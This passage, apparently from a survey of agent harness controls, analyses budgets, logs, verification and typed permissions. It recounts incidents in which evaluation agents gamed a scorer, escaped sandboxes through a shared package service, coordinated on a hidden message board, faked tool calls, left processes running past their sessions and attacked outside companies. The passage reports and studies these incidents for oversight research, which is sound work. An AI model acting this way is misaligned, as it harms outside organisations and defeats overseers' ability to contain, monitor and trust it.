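total attempts = (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)
```

Suppose the three audit workers and the step that combines their reports each have three attempts. That allows 12 attempts without repairs and 36 with two repair rounds. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the worst case rises from 120,000 to 360,000 tokens. The run still needs a token limit, which could stop it long before it has used all its attempts.

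The limit on repair rounds has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own limit that reset after a repair, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The system also has to count the rounds recorded in the log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed their program to keep the count in memory instead, a restart reset it to zero, and their test never ended.

### What types and logs add to the other mechanisms

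Types can make some runtime checks unnecessary. If an L3M program's type doesn't include network access, the harness doesn't need to monitor it for network requests. The harness still has to check facts that are known only during the run, such as which host a program with network access contacts.

Types can also set how much the harness charges to a budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a budget for potential damage across many agents, with a charge for each type of effect based on how much of its harm could be permanent. The runtime looks up the type in a trusted registry, so an agent can't label a dangerous action as harmless. If an effect isn't in the registry, the runtime charges the highest rate that could apply. An error in the registry can therefore cause a wrong charge as well as a wrong permission.

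Logs let other people check budgets and verdicts after the run. In L3M, a program can calculate the cost of each task and the number of rejected calls from the same records that determine what the model sees. Bhardwaj and colleagues' system reports a run as finished only if every completed step has a gate's verdict in a hash-chained log, which anyone with the run's folder can confirm.

The log shows that a gate accepted the work, but the gate may be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own collection of workflows that would pass even if the thing they were supposed to check was missing. A worker could satisfy such a gate by deleting its own output. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged results, but they accepted 23.3% when the team damaged the results in new ways. The log would have recorded all these acceptances as valid verdicts.

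### Mechanisms that work against each other

*Agent Mesh* contains the most detailed record of such conflicts. It analyses 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and repair software. In twelve of them, checks blocked correct work. The most wasteful of these began with a wrong diagnosis, after which the harness let an agent read and write only the files named in that diagnosis. The fault was in another file, so the agent used 107 turns without producing an accepted change.

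In another incident, an agent repeated the same successful tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. The error controls detected nothing, and the step budget was large enough for the loop to continue until a person stopped it. A control that measures progress can catch such loops, but it can also mistake progress for a stall. The platform's version compared the names of failed checks instead of their results. It therefore treated repairs as stalled on the third round even when they were working, and one run went from six finished components to three.

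Retries also interfered with verification. A test checked that a service had published one event, but events from earlier attempts were still visible to it. The service worked correctly, yet no change to its code could have made the test pass. Each attempt therefore needs a clean environment. The log also has to distinguish a blocked duplicate, a stalled agent and an exhausted budget. The platform treated all three as fatal failures, although blocking a duplicate means that the control has worked.

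The team that runs the platform diagnosed its own incidents and was more likely to record interesting ones, so these counts don't show how common such conflicts are elsewhere.

### Separating the contributions

No published study seems to remove budgets, logs, verification and types one at a time from the same system. Several come close, but they cover fewer mechanisms or change more than one thing at once.

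*WebAgents* (2026) removes verification, run-time permission checks and output validation, one at a time, from a platform for hosting agents. The tests run offline with simulated models and services. Some related checks stay active in each test, so an attack that still fails doesn't show that the system would be safe without those checks.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) uses a live model on 241 simulated science tasks. Removing the checks that block invalid or repeatedly useless actions raised the number of tasks with such errors from 0 to 30. An increase was expected, since the checks block the same errors that the study counts. The team also did only one run of each version that had a part removed.

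*FinCUABuild* (2026) tests agents that build benchmark tasks for financial software. Separate stages with typed handoffs produced executable tasks 73.8% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a single controller with the same budget. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of types, because the division of work changed along with the handoffs. In another ablation, removing the part that ties tasks to real sources raised the accuracy of the ag
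-built verifiers from 72.3% to 88.5%, but only 10.4% of the tasks could run, so a comparison based on verifier accuracy alone would have ranked the worse system higher.

How much a component contributes also depends on the task. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates verifiers and tests it with parts of the verification process removed. Removing the component that turns evidence and rules into verdicts lowered the system's agreement score from 0.787 to 0.250 on simulated customer service, but by only 0.032 on software repairs.

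*Agent Mesh* describes a less controlled comparison. For components too large to divide, the platform skipped most of its usual tests and approval stages. These runs were the first to reach a working preview, but they revealed faults that the skipped stages had hidden. The team chose this mode for particular projects, so differences between projects may explain part of the result.

A full comparison of the four mechanisms, with each turned on or off, would require 16 configurations. With 37 tasks and three attempts per task, as in the L3M evaluation, that makes 1,776 runs. If each run used 7.7 million tokens, as a typical successful L3M attempt does, the comparison would use almost 14 billion tokens. The configurations without an event log would also require a different harness, because L3M computes everything the model sees from its log.

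## What the mechanisms contribute to safety and human oversight

Most of the tests so far measured how well agents finish their work within the rules. Safety also depends on what happens when an agent breaks the rules, and how much each mechanism protects against this depends on why the agent breaks them. In the authentication audit, a worker could make a mistake, such as overwriting the wrong file. Text it reads, such as a code comment claiming that the developer has approved the fix, could mislead it. Or the worker could pursue a goal that its operators never authorized. For example, if training has rewarded it for passing checks, it might try to change the check instead of doing the audit.

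A control that covers most cases will stop most mistakes, because mistakes aren't aimed at its weak points. A person who plants a misleading comment looks for those weak points, but usually has to guess in advance how the harness works. An agent with an unauthorized goal can examine its controls while running under them and try again after every refusal.

| | Agent makes a mistake | Text misleads the agent | Agent pursues an unauthorized goal |
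|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | End loops and limit waste | Limit how many actions the text can trigger | Limit how long the agent can search for a gap |
| Event logs | Show where the error began | Show what the agent read before it acted | Help if the agent can't influence what the harness records |
| Verification | Catches errors that the verifier doesn't share | Catches departures from the task, unless the same text misleads the verifier | Becomes a target, because the agent may try to satisfy or alter the check |
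| Types and permissions | Block accidental actions outside the task | Block actions that the agent has no permission for | Hold if every route to the outside goes through them and none has a flaw the agent can exploit |

The trusted base also grows from left to right. To contain mistakes, the harness has to count tokens, record events and check permissions correctly. To contain misleading text, the operator also needs correct rules about which sources may influence which actions, like the policies in CXI. If the agent pursues an unauthorized goal, the trusted base includes everything the agent can reach, such as the sandbox, the network, stored passwords and any service it shares with other agents. The agent may look for flaws that ordinary mistakes would not trigger.

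### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through the same internal package service. Agents used this service to leave messages for one another and then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

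The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly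 to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a transcript check, so the answers would have passed.

This was mostly a case of agents pursuing an unauthorized goal, although the messages they read also influenced them. Some agents assigned work to others, and METR notes that the recipients may have taken these messages as instructions. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, even though the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

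### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

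The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's systems but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. It had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the setting was a simulation. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

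Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of alignment. The operator's own prompt misled the agents. A defence that tracks the source of text would not have flagged the prompt, because such defences treat the operator's text as trusted. This description fits Opus 4.7 less well, since it continued after recognizing that its target was real.

| | OpenAI's evaluation | Anthropic's evaluations |
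|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Present, but agents got around it through a shared service | Missing, although the prompt claimed otherwise |
| Checks on actions | Production safeguards turned off | Production safeguards turned off |
| Verification of results | Checked the answer, but not how the agent had found it | Not reported |
| Logs | Complete enough for a detailed reconstruction, but with some false entries | Complete enough for a later review, but nobody monitored them in real time |
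| Budgets | Present, but some were far larger than in OpenAI's products | Not reported |

Nobody can rerun these incidents with different controls, so any claim that another mechanism would have prevented them is an inference. A network rule that blocked every address outside the exercise would probably have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, since each required internet access.

Types would probably not have been enough in OpenAI's case. A typed harness could have permitted each agent only to install packages, but the package service could also carry messages and contact outside servers, which nobody had intended. The safety proof for ETAS assumes that tools have no effects beyond those they declare, and this service would have broken that assumption. Giving each agent a separate copy of the service would probably have removed the message board, but might not have removed the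 route to the internet.

OpenAI designed and ran tests of some of its own safeguards on the case after it knew what had happened. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested.

### Budgets limit scale

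A budget limits how much an agent can do, but not how much harm each action can cause. Roughly:

```
total harm ≤ number of actions × greatest harm from one action
```

Mythos 5 affected 15 systems by publishing a single package. In the audit, a single pull request containing a password could do more damage than a thousand repeated file reads. Permissions and checks before each action reduce the damage an action can do, while a budget reduces only the number of actions unless it counts potential damage toward its limit, as *The Irreversibility Budget* proposes.

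Limiting the number of actions is still useful against an agent that searches for a gap. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding one. If n agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ
```

This gives about 1% for 100 agents and 63% for 10,000. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. An agent that found something could also post it on the board, so they did not all have to search independently. For example, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys and shared them with the rest.

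OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more tokens for reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Smaller budgets would therefore probably have reduced participation, but they would also have made the evaluation less useful, since OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do.

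Giving each agent its own budget doesn't control a group of agents that cooperate. In METR's account, some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments. These experiments would probably ruin the persuaded agents' own tasks but give the group information. Some agents also set up programs to report back to the board after the agents' own runs had ended. A limit on the whole evaluation would have restricted the group more directly, but it could not have undone what an agent had already set up elsewhere.

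### Logs help people reconstruct events

Neither company could have explained its incidents without logs. METR worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which a hash chain couldn't have shown.

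METR also found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, where the transcript showed one command but the system had run another. A hash chain would not have exposed them. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

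### Too much for people to read

Even a good log doesn't help until somebody examines it and acts. OpenAI had several chances to do so:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the agents' message board; on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
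| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the package service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The evaluations resumed with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders saw the message board, but OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until its July review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

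The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts in their six days at OpenAI's offices. METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. At about 20,000 tokens an hour, a transcript of one million tokens takes 50 hours to read, and 1,300 of them would take more than 30 working years. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided.

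These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they investigated. One suggested that a harmful change to Hugging Face's code was less serious because other agents on the board had approved it. Separating duties, as L3M does, therefore helps only if the approver doesn't share the goal of the agent it supervises.

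NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layers of automated review that OpenAI now uses to decide what people should see. Simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and an investigating agent examines anything that still looks suspicious. For most activity that passes the first layer, a random 5% also goes on for review, which can reveal what the classifiers miss. Training runs of the most capable models go straight to the second layer.

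According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses what happened on 27 June, when people received an alert and let the run continue.

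The new system has been tested in at least one real incident. In September, a misconfiguration let a model in training reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what to look for and the recorded agents could not react to the monitor.

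### Safety cases

A company can also be required to argue in advance that its controls are sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, developers would use their own models to attack the sandbox and every service a model could reach. They would also store transcripts so that nobody can change them. For monitoring, they would watch runs live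 and pause them automatically before they cause harm.

Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would also review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The proposal covers only this stage of training, not later use of the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but had begun to use them by November. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the full proposal far better than earlier practice but doubts it would be enough.

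A safety case can combine evidence from the separate mechanisms. For the claim "no agent in this run can reach the internet", the evidence might include the permissions of every tool, a test of the network and a log of blocked connections. But a safety case written before July could have included the true claim that OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, yet omitted the route through the package service. The value of a safety case depends on whether reviewers look for such routes or only check that the document is complete.

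### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must remain aware that people tend to trust it too much.

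An amendment delayed both duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

An append-only event log would meet much of Article 12, which doesn't explicitly require a hash chain or the ability to replay a run. Article 14 is harder to satisfy with software alone. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June but judged that they didn't need to.

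The two articles would not normally cover the authentication audit, because checking source code isn't one of the listed uses. They probably wouldn't have covered the July evaluations either, since the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. But an operator who uses the same orchestrator to rank job applicants would have to comply with them.

### How much assurance structural limits give

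Budgets, permissions and isolation are structural limits, which restrict an agent from the outside. Their main advantage over instructions is that they don't depend on the model's compliance. The July agents had clear instructions about which methods counted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a similar argument for the research phase. Because the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it trains its most capable models without live internet access and relies heavily on sandboxes.

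Structural limits can also stop agents that have already begun to cause harm. METR found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day the company says it cut them off. Many of the runs had already ended by then, for reasons METR could not determine, so the loss of access wasn't the only cause of the decline in activity.

The opposing argument is that structural limits can give false assurance. Confidence in containment made it seem acceptable for both companies to turn off other safeguards when measuring what their models could do. Anthropic writes that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Its own evaluations lacked containment from the start, while OpenAI's agents were capable enough to find unknown flaws in theirs. The September incident came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research systems.

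OpenAI accepts this argument too, concluding from the July incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It recommends several independent controls. A second control adds little if one fault can disable both, just as a second model judge adds little if it makes the same errors as the first. The package service created a weakness of this kind. It was supposed to give agents software while keeping them off the internet, and nothing in it kept them apart from one another, so it undermined both kinds of isolation.

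The two positions conflict less when applied to particular situations. Structural limits can give strong assurance against mistakes and misleading text if somebody has tested the actual configuration, because neither is likely to expose an unknown flaw in the sandbox. The limits mainly delay a very capable agent with an unauthorized goal. People could have stopped the runs during the roughly three days between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the break-in.

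Using that time depends on monitoring, which may become less reliable. Today's monitors benefit when models write down that they intend to cheat, as the July agents often did. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company's leaders have proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before a model crosses each set capability threshold, and that the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They did not specify how to enforce this.
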